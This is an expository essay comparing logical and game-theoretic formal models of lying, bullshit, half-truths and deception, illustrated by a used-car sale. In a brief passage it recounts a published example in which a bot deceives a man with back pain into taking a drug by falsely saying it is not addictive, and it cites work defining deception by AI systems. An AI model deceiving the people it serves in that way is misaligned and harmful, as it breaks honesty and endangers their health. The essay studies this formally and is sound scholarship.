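# Logical and game-theoretic models of deception: what each can represent and what each gives up

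## Two ways to model deception and the trade-off between them

Deception is, roughly, deliberately causing others to hold false beliefs, though philosophers have long disagreed about how to define it. Logicians, economists and computer scientists have built formal models of it, which let a reader inspect every assumption and derive what follows. Most of these models are either logical or game-theoretic. Logical models describe who believes what and what a speaker intends a hearer to believe, while game-theoretic models describe what each party stands to gain and are used to work out when misleading someone benefits the deceiver.

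One example can illustrate both models. A man is selling a used car that he knows is unsafe. The buyer does not know this, and she will buy the car if she believes it is safe. He tells her it is safe.

### The sale as a logician writes it

Let p stand for "the car is safe", s for the seller, b for the buyer and ¬ for "not". Logical models use a belief operator, B_i p, which means "agent i believes that p". Operators can nest, so B_s B_b p means that the seller believes that the buyer believes the car is safe. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) adds one operator for intending and another for communicating. Three formulas then describe the sale: B_s ¬p (he believes the car is unsafe), C_sb p (he tells her it is safe) and I_s B_b p (he intends her to believe it). His reason for speaking is that he believes she will reason from "safe" to "buy", which can be written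 as B_s B_b (p ⊃ buy), where ⊃ means "if … then", but none of these formulas represents how much he wants the money.

Separate operators for believing and communicating make it possible to represent an agent that communicates something it does not believe, which some older formalisms did not allow. In FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes it, so every well-formed assertion is sincere. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out that modeling a lie requires relaxing this rule.

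Logicians evaluate such formulas in a possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, which is a set of worlds with arrows showing which worlds each agent considers possible. An agent believes p at a world if p is true at every world the agent's arrows lead to from that world. The car example needs only two worlds, one where the car is safe and one where it is unsafe, and the unsafe one is actual. Before the seller speaks, his arrow from each world leads back to that world, so in the actual world he believes ¬p. The buyer's arrows lead to both worlds, so she believes neither p nor ¬p. She does believe that he believes one or the other, because he has only one arrow from each world she considers possible.

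If the buyer believes the seller, her arrows lead only to the safe world even though she is in the unsafe one, so the model represents her belief as false. The model can also represent nested beliefs without any additions. Following his arrow and then hers leads to the safe world, which means he believes that she believes the car is safe. Following hers and then his shows that she believes he believes it too. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that agents in these models are logically omniscient, meaning that, unlike real car buyers, they believe every logical consequence of what they believe.

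### The sale as a game theorist writes it

A game theorist starts with the possible states of the world and the probability of each. In the basic model in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019), chance picks a state, a Sender observes it and sends a message, and a Receiver who has not seen the state hears the message and makes a decision. Economists call this a sender-receiver game. Each player has payoffs, numbers that measure how much the player values each possible outcome.

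For the car, the states are "safe" and "unsafe", the messages are the same two words, and the buyer's options are to buy or to walk away. Suppose that half of the cars in such sales are safe, so the buyer's prior probability of "safe", before she hears anything, is one half. The seller gets 1 from a sale and 0 otherwise. The buyer gets 1 from a safe car, −2 from an unsafe one and 0 from walking away. If q is her probability that the car is safe after she hears the seller's message, her expected payoff from buying is q − 2(1 − q), which is above zero when q is more than two thirds. This threshold on a probability replaces the logician's distinction between believing and not believing.

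The game theorist then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Players update their beliefs where possible by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If the buyer bought whenever she heard "safe", every seller would say "safe", whatever he was selling. The word would then carry no information, q would stay at one half, and she would do better not to buy. So buying whenever she hears "safe" is not part of any equilibrium of this game, and with these payoffs she never buys.

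The logical model can describe both a buyer who believes the seller and one who does not, but it gives no grounds for expecting one more than the other. The game-theoretic model provides those grounds through the payoffs and the prior, but it has nothing that corresponds to I_s B_b p, the seller's intention that the buyer believe p. The seller has a strategy and a payoff, and any claim about what he intends is the reader's interpretation of them.

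### Deceiving, lying, bullshitting and misleading with the truth

James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), reviews philosophers' definitions of both terms. Under the traditional definition of deception, to deceive is to intentionally give someone a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so if the buyer doesn't believe the seller, the seller has tried to deceive her but failed.

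The seller has still lied. On the traditional account, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The person doesn't have to believe the statement, and the statement doesn't have to be false. If a mechanic repaired the car overnight without telling the seller, "it's safe" is a lie that happens to be true, and a buyer who accepts it has a true belief about the car. Mahon's own example comes from a story by Sartre, in which a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade is not hiding, and they find the comrade there.

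A seller can deceive a buyer without lying, or even without words, by putting a forged inspection sticker on the windscreen. A true remark can also deceive. "I drove my children to school in it this morning" may be accurate and still give the buyer the wrong idea, as the seller intended. Philosophers call this paltering. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, differs in that the speaker does not care whether the statement is true. Logic has a natural place for it, since a speaker who announces p may believe p, believe ¬p, or be uncertain, as van Ditmarsch observes in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011).

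*Reasoning About Deceit*, by Bridewell and Isaac, also uses the example of a used-car salesman, who says that the wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, in which case the wheels are probably bad. He may be bullshitting, with no idea what condition they are in. Or he may be paltering, which here means telling the truth about the wheels to draw attention away from some other fault. His words are the same in all three cases, but the buyer's best next question depends on which of these he is doing, so she has to work out what he is thinking. Bridewell and Isaac argue that this requires a theory of mind, the capacity to represent and reason about the beliefs, desires and intentions of others. They say it also requires a representation of motives, such as whether he ranks selling the car above being truthful.

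A successful bullshitter is a problem case for the traditional definition. Suppose a seller who has never looked at the brakes persuades a buyer to trust them, and they are faulty. The seller did not believe they were faulty, but he still deceived her under an amended definition that Mahon reports from Thomas Carson, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim himself. From here on, deception means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold, unless a modeller uses the word differently.

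Several definitions of deception leave out intention. Sobel counts a message as deceptive if the Sender expects it to leave the Receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, test whether a signal misleads its receiver into acting in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the system that sent it. They leave out intention so that the test can be applied to AI systems without settling whether such systems have intentions.

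Economists also distinguish lying from deceiving. In the model in *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), a sender's payoff falls as the message moves further from what the shared language prescribes, and falls separately as the receiver's belief moves further from the sender's own. Suppose sellers score their cars out of ten and everybody knows they add two points. A seller who calls his six an eight has said something untrue, but the buyer subtracts two and understands him correctly. If he honestly reports a six, she believes the car is a four.

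### Sarkadi's claim

The claim that each family of models gives something up to gain its strengths comes from Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, a June preprint that he marked as work in progress. Sarkadi, a computer scientist at King's College London, sorts AI research on deception into six areas, two of which concern us here, and notes what each leaves out. He argues more broadly against reducing deception to one narrow aspect at a time. His own definition requires an intention to mislead and an ulterior goal, but the attempt does not have to succeed.

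Sarkadi cites logical work by Sakama and van Ditmarsch, among others, and grants that such formalisms capture deceptive communication elegantly and rigorously. But he writes that they cannot represent "socio-cognitive aspects such as degrees of trust, bias, and ToM" (theory of mind). Trust is the degree to which a hearer expects a speaker's statements to be true, and bias is a systematic departure from correct inference, such as believing speakers by default. He describes the trade-off as between representational power and rigour. If he is right, a logician can express that a buyer believes a seller, but not that she trusts him less than she trusts her cousin, or that she tends to believe whoever is talking. The logician also couldn't represent the seller working out how she will interpret his words.

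Theory of mind is the most important item on that list. Sarkadi had already argued in *Deception* (2018) that an agent needs a model of the other's mind to deceive, but not to lie. The seller can lie just by asserting what he thinks is false. But if a buyer thinks he is a liar, he might deceive her more effectively by telling the truth, and he can see that only by considering how she will interpret what he says.

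Sarkadi makes the opposite criticism of game-theoretic models. Researchers can use them to find the best deceptive strategy for a single agent, or an equilibrium among several. But he says the models contain "no representation, architecture or model of the agents' knowledge that changes"; the modellers merely assume it. He concludes that these approaches "sacrifice representation and generality for simplicity and efficiency" in specific, well-defined set-ups.

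The studies he lists at this point deal with path-planning, defence against cyber-attacks, repeated games between learning agents and similar problems. They do not include sender-receiver games of the kind Sobel analyses, so applying the charge to the economists' models goes beyond his survey. Chen and colleagues object instead that game-theoretic accounts presume full rationality and miss deception that has no strategy behind it. Sakama and colleagues see less a defect than a difference in aims, since game theorists study the effects of lying in strategic settings and the logicians want to know what lying is.

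Sarkadi's two verdicts run together four qualities that need not rise and fall together:

- Rigour means exact definitions from which one can prove consequences. Game theorists prove theorems as well, so logicians have no monopoly on it.
- Representational power is the range of facts about agents and their minds that a modeller can state explicitly. Sarkadi's own list of what it should cover includes nested beliefs, the agents' theories of each other's minds, and the ways in which agents change one another's beliefs, on purpose or by accident.
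- Generality is the range of situations that one model fits without rebuilding. The formula I_s B_b p works for any statement whatever, while the game above, with its −2 for an unsafe car, describes one kind of sale.
- Tractability is how feasible it remains to compute a model's answers as the problem grows. Two worlds fit on a napkin; a hundred independent yes-or-no facts about the car would make 2^100 of them. Simplicity is no guarantee of it, as anyone who has tried to solve chess from its rules will know.

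If logicians have not included degrees of trust in their models, that is a gap, but it is a trade-off only if including them would make the models less rigorous.

With those distinctions in hand, the claim breaks into four premises, each of which could be true or false without the others:

1. Logics capture deception by communication rigorously.
2. Logics cannot represent degrees of trust, bias or theory of mind.
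3. Payoff models contain no model of agents' changing knowledge.
4. Leaving that out is what makes payoff models tractable.

The premise about trust, bias and theory of mind could mean that no logician has represented these things so far, or that none could. Sarkadi's wording suggests the second, stronger reading. A single working logic of graded trust would refute that reading for trust, but bias and theory of mind would each need a separate test. The premise about tractability is causal. Establishing it would require showing that payoff models are easy to compute with and that they would stop being so if the agents' knowledge were put back in.

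## Lying and deceiving defined by belief and intention

Sarkadi accepts that logicians model deception by communication rigorously. Most of their definitions fit on one line, so a reader can check what each clause does and what follows from it.

### Four operators

The definitions use the operators B, I and C from the car sale, and a fourth operator, E. The formula E_i p means that i brings it about that p through i's own agency. If the buyer's cousin persuades her that the car is safe, the cousin brings about her belief, even if the seller wanted her to have it.

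Sakama and colleagues use the first three, in a logic they call BIC. It models intention and communication the way it models belief, each with its own arrows between possible worlds. Communication covers any method of informing someone, with or without words. The axioms rule out contradictory beliefs, intentions and messages, and they imply that agents who intend or communicate something believe that they do. The axioms are sound and complete, meaning that the formulas provable from them are exactly those that hold in every model of this kind.

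### A lie, clause by clause

The three formulas that described the sale, joined by ∧ ("and"), make up the definition of a lie:

C_sb p ∧ B_s ¬p ∧ I_s B_b p

Each clause of the definition excludes a case that is not lying. C_sb p excludes a seller who thinks the car is unsafe and hopes the buyer will think otherwise, but who has said nothing. B_s ¬p excludes an honest seller who wants the buyer to believe her. I_s B_b p excludes a seller who jokes that the car once won Le Mans.

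The intention clause is too narrow for some cases, as Sakama and colleagues show with an example from Mahon. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and the agent does not suspect that the boss knows. If the boss tells him there are no informants in the organisation, he can hardly intend the agent to believe it. He intends the agent to think that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore define a second kind of lie, a lie about truthfulness, which replaces I_s B_b p with I_s B_b B_s p.

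### Bullshit, withholding and half-truth

Suppose the seller took the car in part exchange an hour ago and has not looked at it. He tells the buyer it is safe, with no idea whether it is. That is bullshit:

C_sb p ∧ ¬B_s p ∧ ¬B_s ¬p

The basic formula for bullshit has no intention clause, because some bullshitters do not care what the hearer believes. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant who charges by the hour and only needs to sound expert. A salesman on commission does care, so for his case they add the intention clause I_s B_b p and call the result intentional bullshit.

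Now suppose the seller knows the car is unsafe and keeps quiet so that she will not find out. He is withholding the information ¬p:

¬C_sb ¬p ∧ B_s ¬p ∧ I_s ¬B_b ¬p

A half-truth takes more writing. Let d stand for "I drove my children to school in it this morning", which is true. The seller's remark is a half-truth if all of the following hold:

- C_sb d ∧ B_s d ∧ I_s B_b d: he tells her d, believes it and intends her to believe it.
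- B_s ¬p ∧ ¬C_sb ¬p ∧ I_s B_b p: he believes the car is unsafe, does not tell her so and intends her to believe it is safe.
- ¬B_s B_b p ∧ B_s B_b (d ⊃ p): he does not think she believes it is safe yet, but he thinks she takes d to imply it.

Lying, bullshitting and telling a half-truth are mutually exclusive for any one sentence, and no one can withhold a sentence while communicating it. But one person can fall into more than one category by treating different sentences differently. The seller who mentions the school run also withholds ¬p and so, less obviously, does the liar. The silent seller and the one who never looked at the car each fall into only one category.

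### What follows from the definitions

It is a theorem of BIC that a liar who communicates p also withholds ¬p, because lying satisfies all three clauses of withholding. The liar does not communicate ¬p, because he has communicated p and messages are consistent. He believes ¬p, because lying requires it. He intends her not to believe ¬p, because he intends her to believe p, nobody who believes p also believes ¬p, and an agent in BIC intends whatever follows logically from what he intends.

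Another theorem is that every attempt to make someone believe a statement by communicating it is sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. The speaker believes the statement in the first case, its negation in the second and neither in the third. He cannot believe both because his beliefs must be consistent.

Sakama and colleagues also prove that a conjunction is a lie if one part of it is a lie. If the seller truthfully says that the car has had one owner but lies that it is safe, the combined statement is a lie, because anyone who believes that one part of a conjunction is false believes that the whole is false.

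Bullshit does not combine like this. Suppose the seller remembers that the garage replaced the brakes or the tyres, but not both, and has forgotten which. He tells the buyer that the brakes are new and that the tyres are new. Each statement is bullshit on its own, but Sakama and colleagues point out that their conjunction is not, because he believes it is false. By their definition the conjunction is a lie if he intends her to believe it. This question would probably not have come up in an informal account of bullshit, let alone been settled.

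They propose their ranking of dishonest acts as a set of maxims rather than deriving it. Under these maxims, an agent should not lie if bullshit would achieve the same objective, should do neither if withholding information would, and should prefer a half-truth to all three. The order reflects how far the speaker departs from his own beliefs. A liar asserts what he thinks is false, a bullshitter asserts something he has no belief about, someone who withholds information asserts nothing, and the teller of a half-truth asserts something he believes.

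They also advise lying no more than the objective requires, so a seller who can make the sale by calling the car safe should not add that it will hold its value. They give a moral reason and a selfish one, which is that a bigger lie is easier to detect. But the ranking compares what speakers say and leaves out what happens to hearers. A buyer who hears about the school run may drive away in the same unsafe car as one who is lied to.

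### Rival definitions of deception

Lying, bullshitting, withholding and telling a half-truth depend only on the seller, but deceiving the buyer also depends on her. Logicians have had more trouble defining deception. The formulas above describe a single moment, whereas *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* models how a lie changes what the hearer believes.

In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) checked existing definitions against conditions taken from philosophers. For lying, these came from the traditional definition: a statement, an addressee, disbelief and an intention to deceive, with no requirement that the lie succeed. Heidenreich examined three definitions of lying in modal logic, which has operators such as B and I. Only the one by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, first published in 2010, met all the conditions. Caminada's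 earlier definition, C_i p ∧ B_i ¬p, did not mention a hearer. O'Neill's did, but it implied only that the speaker intends the hearer to think him sincere.

For deception, Heidenreich dropped the requirement of a statement, because people can deceive by the way they dress or behave. He required instead that the hearer end up with the belief and that the deceiver have provided evidence that led her to it. The second condition excludes a seller whose buyer believes the car is safe only because her cousin told her so.

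The candidate definitions came from Firozabadi and colleagues; Meggle; Jones and Firozabadi; O'Neill; and Sakama, Caminada and Herzig. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) gives eight more. In these, the deceiver brings the hearer to a false belief, lets her keep one, makes her give up a true belief, or keeps her from acquiring one. The deceiver can do each of these either by speaking or by staying silent. In the table, m is a piece of evidence and → means "if … then".

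| Definition | Formula or main idea | Fault that Heidenreich found |
|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi and colleagues, 1998 | B_s ¬p ∧ E_s B_b p, with variants for weaker disbelief and for mere attempts | No intention and no evidence; the variants for attempts also lack success |
| Meggle, 2000 | I_s B_b p ∧ B_s ¬p ∧ C_sb m ∧ B_s (C_sb m → B_b p) ∧ (C_sb m → B_b p) | Requires a statement |
| Jones and Firozabadi, 2001 | He does not believe p, but makes her believe he has produced m, which by convention indicates p | No intention |
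| O'Neill, 2003 | I_s B_b p ∧ B_s ¬p ∧ B_b p | No evidence |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010 | Close to the half-truth formula above | No success; requires a statement the speaker believes |
| Sakama and Caminada, 2010 | Eight forms, one of which is that he believes ¬p, communicates p and so brings about B_b p | No evidence |

No definition met every condition. Heidenreich rated those by Meggle, by Jones and Firozabadi and by Sakama and Caminada as the best, because each had only one fault. O'Neill's definition also has only one fault, but it is serious. If the cousin has already convinced the buyer and the seller only hopes she stays convinced, then under O'Neill's formula the seller has deceived her, even though he did nothing. Sakama and colleagues call this result odd.

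The severity of the fault in Meggle's definition depends on what C means. If communication includes wordless methods, as it does in BIC, putting a forged inspection sticker on the windscreen counts as communication, and Meggle's definition covers it. But putting the sticker there then also counts as lying under the BIC definition.

Heidenreich takes Meggle's last clause to mean that the evidence causes the buyer's belief. But if the arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, the clause is true whenever both halves are true, so a buyer who ignored the seller and believed her cousin would satisfy it.

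### Adding the causal link

What these formulas need is a way to write "because". Sakama and colleagues sketched one in 2014 with an operator ⇒, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p and implies that both are true. Deception by lying then becomes:

(C_sb p ∧ B_s ¬p ∧ I_s B_b p) ⇒ B_b p

In one formula, the seller lies to the buyer, and as a consequence she believes the car is safe. The formula includes an addressee, the seller's disbelief and intention, success, and a link from the seller's act to the buyer's belief. Parallel formulas cover intentional bullshit, withholding and half-truth, and the one for withholding needs no statement. Together, these formulas nearly satisfy Heidenreich's list, but Sakama and colleagues describe the sketch as informal and do not work out the properties of deception defined this way.

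Logicians have since developed the same idea in an epistemic causal logic, where deceiving is a causal relation between a speaker's utterance and a hearer's beliefs. The logic distinguishes deception by lying, bluffing, telling the truth and omission. The intention to deceive is optional and marks out one type of deception.

*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) models the causal link differently. In its logic, the seller deceives the buyer about p if he knowingly sees to it that she will believe p, while he believes that p will be false. He "sees to it" if his action guarantees that she will believe p, whatever anyone else does, and her believing it was not inevitable.

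That definition includes success and the seller's agency, but it sets a high standard for causation. If a seller lies to a buyer who might well not have believed him, he has not seen to it that she believes him. By this definition, he has not deceived her even if she does believe him.

The definition is more lenient about intention than Heidenreich's criteria, because it requires knowledge instead. Suppose the seller parks the car in the only free space, knowing that the dim light there will make the buyer think the rusty bodywork is sound. By this definition he deceives her, even if he would have preferred a brighter spot. The formula also does not represent the evidence he used, so it cannot distinguish a lie from a half-truth that produces the same belief.

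Bonnet and colleagues also connect beliefs to choices, which is missing from the other definitions. They classify each possible course of events as good, neutral or bad for each agent. They prove that a persuader can steer someone to an option by making her believe that it may turn out well and that no other option will. They assume that she is an optimist, who chooses the option with the best possible outcome, and that the persuader knows this. In their main example, a bot persuades a man with back pain to take a drug by telling him it is not addictive. From seven assumptions, mostly about what the bot knows, they derive that the bot deceived him malevolently, meaning that it believed his false belief would turn out badly for him.

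None of the formulas in the table, the 2014 causal formulas or the definition by Bonnet and colleagues requires p to be false. Heidenreich does not list this as a separate condition either. Under several of these definitions, the buyer is therefore deceived even if a mechanic has secretly repaired the car and her belief is true. Logic can express the missing condition, since adding ¬p as a clause would solve the problem.

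### Objections to the premise

Philosophers dispute the criteria in Heidenreich's audit, so one could object that passing it means little. Sorensen and Carson deny that every liar intends to deceive, Chisholm and Feehan allow that someone can lie in making a statement they have no belief about, and Adler holds that deception can be unintentional. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) puts twelve philosophical definitions of lying into logical form.

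Heidenreich took the audit's criteria for lying from Mahon's encyclopedia entry, and Sakama and colleagues built their winning definition on Mahon's work, so the audit was not fully independent of the winner. Passing shows that they translated Mahon accurately, but not whether Mahon is right about lying. Mahon also defends a broader definition that accepts an intention to seem sincere, and O'Neill's definition would pass by that standard too.

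This objection counts against treating any one formula as the correct definition, but not against rigour. A logician can still state each rival definition exactly and work out what follows from it, which is all the premise requires.

A more technical objection is that BIC's intention operator makes agents intend every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they intend, which real people do not. For example, a seller who intends the buyer to believe that the car is safe also intends her to believe that it is safe or red.

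The damage is limited, though. BIC does not make agents intend everything they foresee. For example, the seller can believe that a buyer who takes the car will crash it without intending the crash. The definition of a lie does not depend on the faulty principle, but some of the theorems do. Without the principle, the proof that a liar also withholds fails. The proof that intended communication is sincere, a lie or bullshit still works because it relies only on facts about belief. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* offers an alternative operator for effects that an agent brings about deliberately, and uses it to define manipulation and express deception.

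Another objection is that a definition of lying does not predict when anyone will lie. Sakama and colleagues partly address this with what they call lies with objectives. In their example, a salesperson wants a customer to believe that she will buy a product. The salesperson does not think she believes this yet, but thinks she will believe it if she believes the product is of high quality. That gives the salesperson a reason to lie about the quality, but the formula cannot represent how the commission compares with the risk of getting caught. Heidenreich lists reasoning about when to lie among the problems that still need work.

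Predicting lies is a different task from defining them, so this objection does not refute the premise either. It does point to a drawback, because models that are easier to apply can lose distinctions that the definitions make. Heidenreich discusses a model by Rahwan and colleagues in which agents argue in public and have payoffs that depend on which arguments win. In this model, an agent lies by putting forward arguments it does not accept. The model can be used to analyse when lying benefits an agent, but its definition does not separate lies from bullshit, since it does not require the agent to believe that those arguments are false. Heidenreich observed that nobody in the field had yet addressed this trade-off between simplicity and correctness. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli have since defined deception for agents in causal games, drawing on the philosophical literature.

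## How a lie changes the hearer's beliefs

Sarkadi criticizes game-theoretic models partly because they don't represent how agents' knowledge changes. Dynamic epistemic logic does represent this. An announcement transforms one possible-worlds model into another, so a logician can compare what the buyer believes before and after the seller speaks. Van Ditmarsch applies this method to lies in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*. Most definitions of deception in the previous section needed an extra clause, B_b p, to make the deception succeed, but here the buyer's new belief follows from the update.

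### Removing arrows

The procedure has four steps, and the car sale is enough to show all of them:

1. Start from a possible-worlds model, here the two-world model of the sale. The unsafe world is the actual one, and only the seller can tell the two apart.
2. Check the precondition for a lie, B_s ¬p. In the unsafe world the seller believes ¬p, so if he says "it's safe" he is lying.
3. Remove each of the buyer's arrows that leads to a world where the seller does not believe p. He believes p only in the safe world, so she loses her arrows to the unsafe one. His own arrows stay as they were.
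4. Read off the new beliefs. The buyer's arrows now lead only to the safe world, so she believes p and thinks the seller was sincere, while he still believes ¬p.

An older logic of truthful announcements deletes every world where the statement is false, instead of removing arrows. This cannot work for a lie told by someone who knows the facts, because it would delete the actual world. Deleting worlds also leaves everyone's beliefs correct if they were correct before the announcement. Van Ditmarsch therefore uses arrow removal, which Gerbrandy and Groeneveld had proposed in 1997.

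An axiom connects what the buyer believes after the lie to what she believed before it. Let [!_s φ] mean "after the seller truthfully announces φ" and [¡_s φ] mean "after the seller lies that φ". The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and ↔ means "if and only if":

[¡_s φ] B_b ψ ↔ (B_s ¬φ → B_b [!_s φ] ψ)

In words, the buyer believes ψ after the lie if and only if, provided the seller believes ¬φ, she already believed that ψ would hold after a truthful announcement of φ. Inside her belief, the axiom uses the upright exclamation mark of a truthful announcement because she takes the lie for the truth. The matching axiom for the seller's beliefs keeps the inverted mark of a lie because he knows he is lying.

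Substituting p for both φ and ψ tests the axiom on the car. The buyer considers two worlds possible. In the safe one, p is still true after a truthful announcement of p. In the unsafe one, the seller could not truthfully announce p, so the condition holds trivially. Since the condition holds in both worlds, the right-hand side is true and she will believe p. A logician can apply such axioms repeatedly to translate any claim about beliefs after a lie into one about beliefs before it. Van Ditmarsch uses this translation to prove that his axioms are complete.

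### Bluffing, and lying from outside

A speaker who announces p while believing neither p nor ¬p is bluffing, in van Ditmarsch's terminology. Sakama and colleagues call this bullshit. A model of a bluff needs more than two worlds. Suppose there are four. The seller has inspected the car in two of them and has not in the other two, and each pair has one world where the car is safe and one where it is unsafe. The seller's arrows connect the two worlds where he has not inspected the car, because he cannot tell which he is in. The buyer's arrows lead to all four.

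When he says the car is safe, she keeps only her arrows to worlds where he believes it is. The only such world is the one where he has inspected the car and found it safe, so she comes to believe that the car is safe and that he has checked. The update is the same whether he is sincere, lying or bluffing, and only its precondition differs.

Whether a statement is a bluff or a lie can depend on its wording. A seller who has never looked at the car is bluffing if he says "it's safe", but lying if he says "I believe it's safe", because he knows he has no such belief. Van Ditmarsch prefers to count both as bluffs, and he shows how to rewrite any statement to remove the ambiguity.

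In a simpler version of the logic, the announcement comes from an outside observer who can see which world is actual, rather than from one of the agents. Van Ditmarsch compares a truthful observer to a benevolent god and a lying one to the devil. The observer has no mistaken beliefs, so the only precondition for a lie is that the statement is false. The observer also cannot bluff, because bluffing requires being unsure whether the statement is true.

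When the seller sincerely says p, the effect is the same as if a god announced that the seller believes p. The seller's lie can't be replaced in the same way by having the devil announce "the seller believes the car is safe", because everyone in the model believes the devil, including the seller. His only arrow from the unsafe world leads to a world where he does not believe the car is safe, so the announcement removes that arrow and makes his beliefs inconsistent. This is van Ditmarsch's main reason for giving lies between agents their own logic.

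### Three kinds of hearer

So far the buyer has had no opinion about the car. Suppose instead that her mechanic has convinced her that it is unsafe, and the seller then tells her it is safe. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* has a model for each of three responses:

| Hearer | Belief after the lie, if she was undecided | Belief after the lie, if she thought the car unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | The car is safe | Everything, including contradictions |
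| Rejects what contradicts her beliefs | The car is safe | The car is unsafe |
| Revises her beliefs | The car is safe | The car is safe |

The hearer who believes everything she is told follows the procedure above. After she talks to the mechanic, her arrows lead only to the unsafe world. The seller does not believe p there, so the procedure removes all her arrows. She then believes every formula, including that the car is safe and that it is unsafe, because her arrows lead to no world where a formula could be false. The logic is still consistent, but it no longer describes a realistic buyer.

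The sceptical hearer first checks whether she already believes the opposite of what the seller says. If she does, she keeps her belief about the car but may still draw a conclusion about the seller. In the two-world model, she believes he knows the car is unsafe, so she concludes he is lying. If she had thought he believed the car was safe, she would have concluded he was mistaken. The seller may not know whether she believed him, and the axiom for his beliefs after the lie allows for both possibilities.

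The third hearer needs a richer model, in which she ranks worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. After hearing from the mechanic, she finds the unsafe world most plausible but has not ruled out the safe one. When the seller speaks, she considers it most plausible that he is telling the truth, less plausible that he is bluffing, and least plausible that he is lying. This ranking overrides her earlier ranking of worlds, so the safe world becomes the most plausible and she believes the car is safe. The unsafe world stays in the model as a less plausible one, so she can go back to believing the car is unsafe if the brakes fail.

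Van Ditmarsch discusses a similar hearer in the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever lied. A man tells a bank clerk that he has $800 in his account. Her screen shows $300, but she decides the bank's records must be wrong, apologises and gives him the $800.

The modeller, not the logic, decides which kind of hearer a buyer is, and also decides to rank truth above bluffing and bluffing above lying. Van Ditmarsch thinks this ranking is about as charitable as a hearer can be, and that it fits how people normally interpret one another. It may not fit hearers who distrust the speaker, such as someone buying from a used-car salesman.

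In *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) offer another way to handle contradictory announcements. They took the idea from Coup, a game in which players lie about their cards and can challenge one another to show them. When a player hears "I have this card" and later "I don't have it", she concludes that the other player is lying, and she may challenge. The contradiction does not lead her to believe everything.

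A logic with three truth values can model a hearer who receives conflicting announcements about a card. In this logic, a statement can be both true and false in the same world. Neither announcement eliminates such a world, so the hearer still considers it possible. She has conflicting information about the card, but her other beliefs stay consistent. If the speaker then has to show the card, a further update makes the statement either true or false again, but not both.

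Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch argue that their approach is more economical than ranking worlds by plausibility. But one version of their model can't distinguish a liar from a player who is mistaken or acting at random, which is a serious loss in a model of deception. They leave a full analysis of Coup to future work.

### Statements that change their own truth

The lies so far have all been about the car, and calling a car safe doesn't make it safe. But announcing a statement about beliefs can change the beliefs it describes.

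The standard example is a Moore sentence, named after G. E. Moore, of the form "p, and you don't believe p". Suppose the seller tells the undecided buyer, "The car is safe, and you don't believe it." If she trusts him, she comes to believe that the car is safe, which makes the second half of the sentence false. She cannot go on believing the whole sentence, because she would have to believe both that the car is safe and that she does not believe it. Van Ditmarsch therefore does not require the hearer of a successful lie to believe the exact statement afterwards. For a Moore sentence, it is enough that she believes p.

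A lie can also become true, as van Ditmarsch shows with a riddle about consecutive numbers. Someone whispers a whole number, zero or higher, to Anne and another to Bill. Both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3, so Anne thinks Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks Anne has 2 or 4. In the honest version, they have this conversation:

- Anne says she does not know Bill's number. This rules out her having 0, because she would then know that he had 1.
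- Bill says he does not know Anne's number. This rules out his having 1, because he would then have been choosing between 0 and 2, and Anne has just ruled out 0.
- Anne says she now knows his number, which must be 3.
- Bill says he now knows hers. If she had 4, she would still be unsure whether he had 3 or 5, so she must have 2.

Now suppose that Anne begins honestly but Bill lies and says he knows her number. Anne can believe this, since he would know it if he had 1. She concludes that he has 1 and says, sincerely but wrongly, that she knows his number. Because she believed his lie, Bill can now work out her number, as he claimed he already had. She must have 2, since if she had 4, she would have thought that he had 3 or 5 and realised that he could not know her number.

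If Anne instead opens with a lie, saying that she knows Bill's number, Bill catches it, because he thinks she has 2 or 4 and she could not know his number in either case. If he believes everything he hears, he ends up with no arrows. If he is sceptical, he remains unsure whether she has 2 or 4, but van Ditmarsch points out that he has an informal reason to favour 2. With 2, she would have thought that Bill might have 1, in which case he would have believed her. With 4, she would have known that he would not believe her. This inference assumes that Anne would not bother with a lie she knew would fail, which is an assumption about her motives that the logic cannot represent.

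Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, study statements like these in general. They leave the speaker out of the model and call a false statement a lie, as van Ditmarsch does for the devil. They then classify statements by what an announcement is guaranteed to do to their truth:

| | True after the announcement | False after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **True before it** | Successful: "the car is safe" | Self-refuting: "the car is safe, and you don't believe it" |
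| **False before it** | True lie: "the car is safe, or you believe it is" | Impossible lie: "the car is safe" |

In the true lie, the seller tells the buyer that either the car is safe or she believes it is safe. Both halves of the statement are false at first, because the car is unsafe and she is undecided. She knows that she does not yet believe the car is safe, so she infers that the first half must be true. She then believes that the car is safe, which makes the second half true even though the car is still unsafe.

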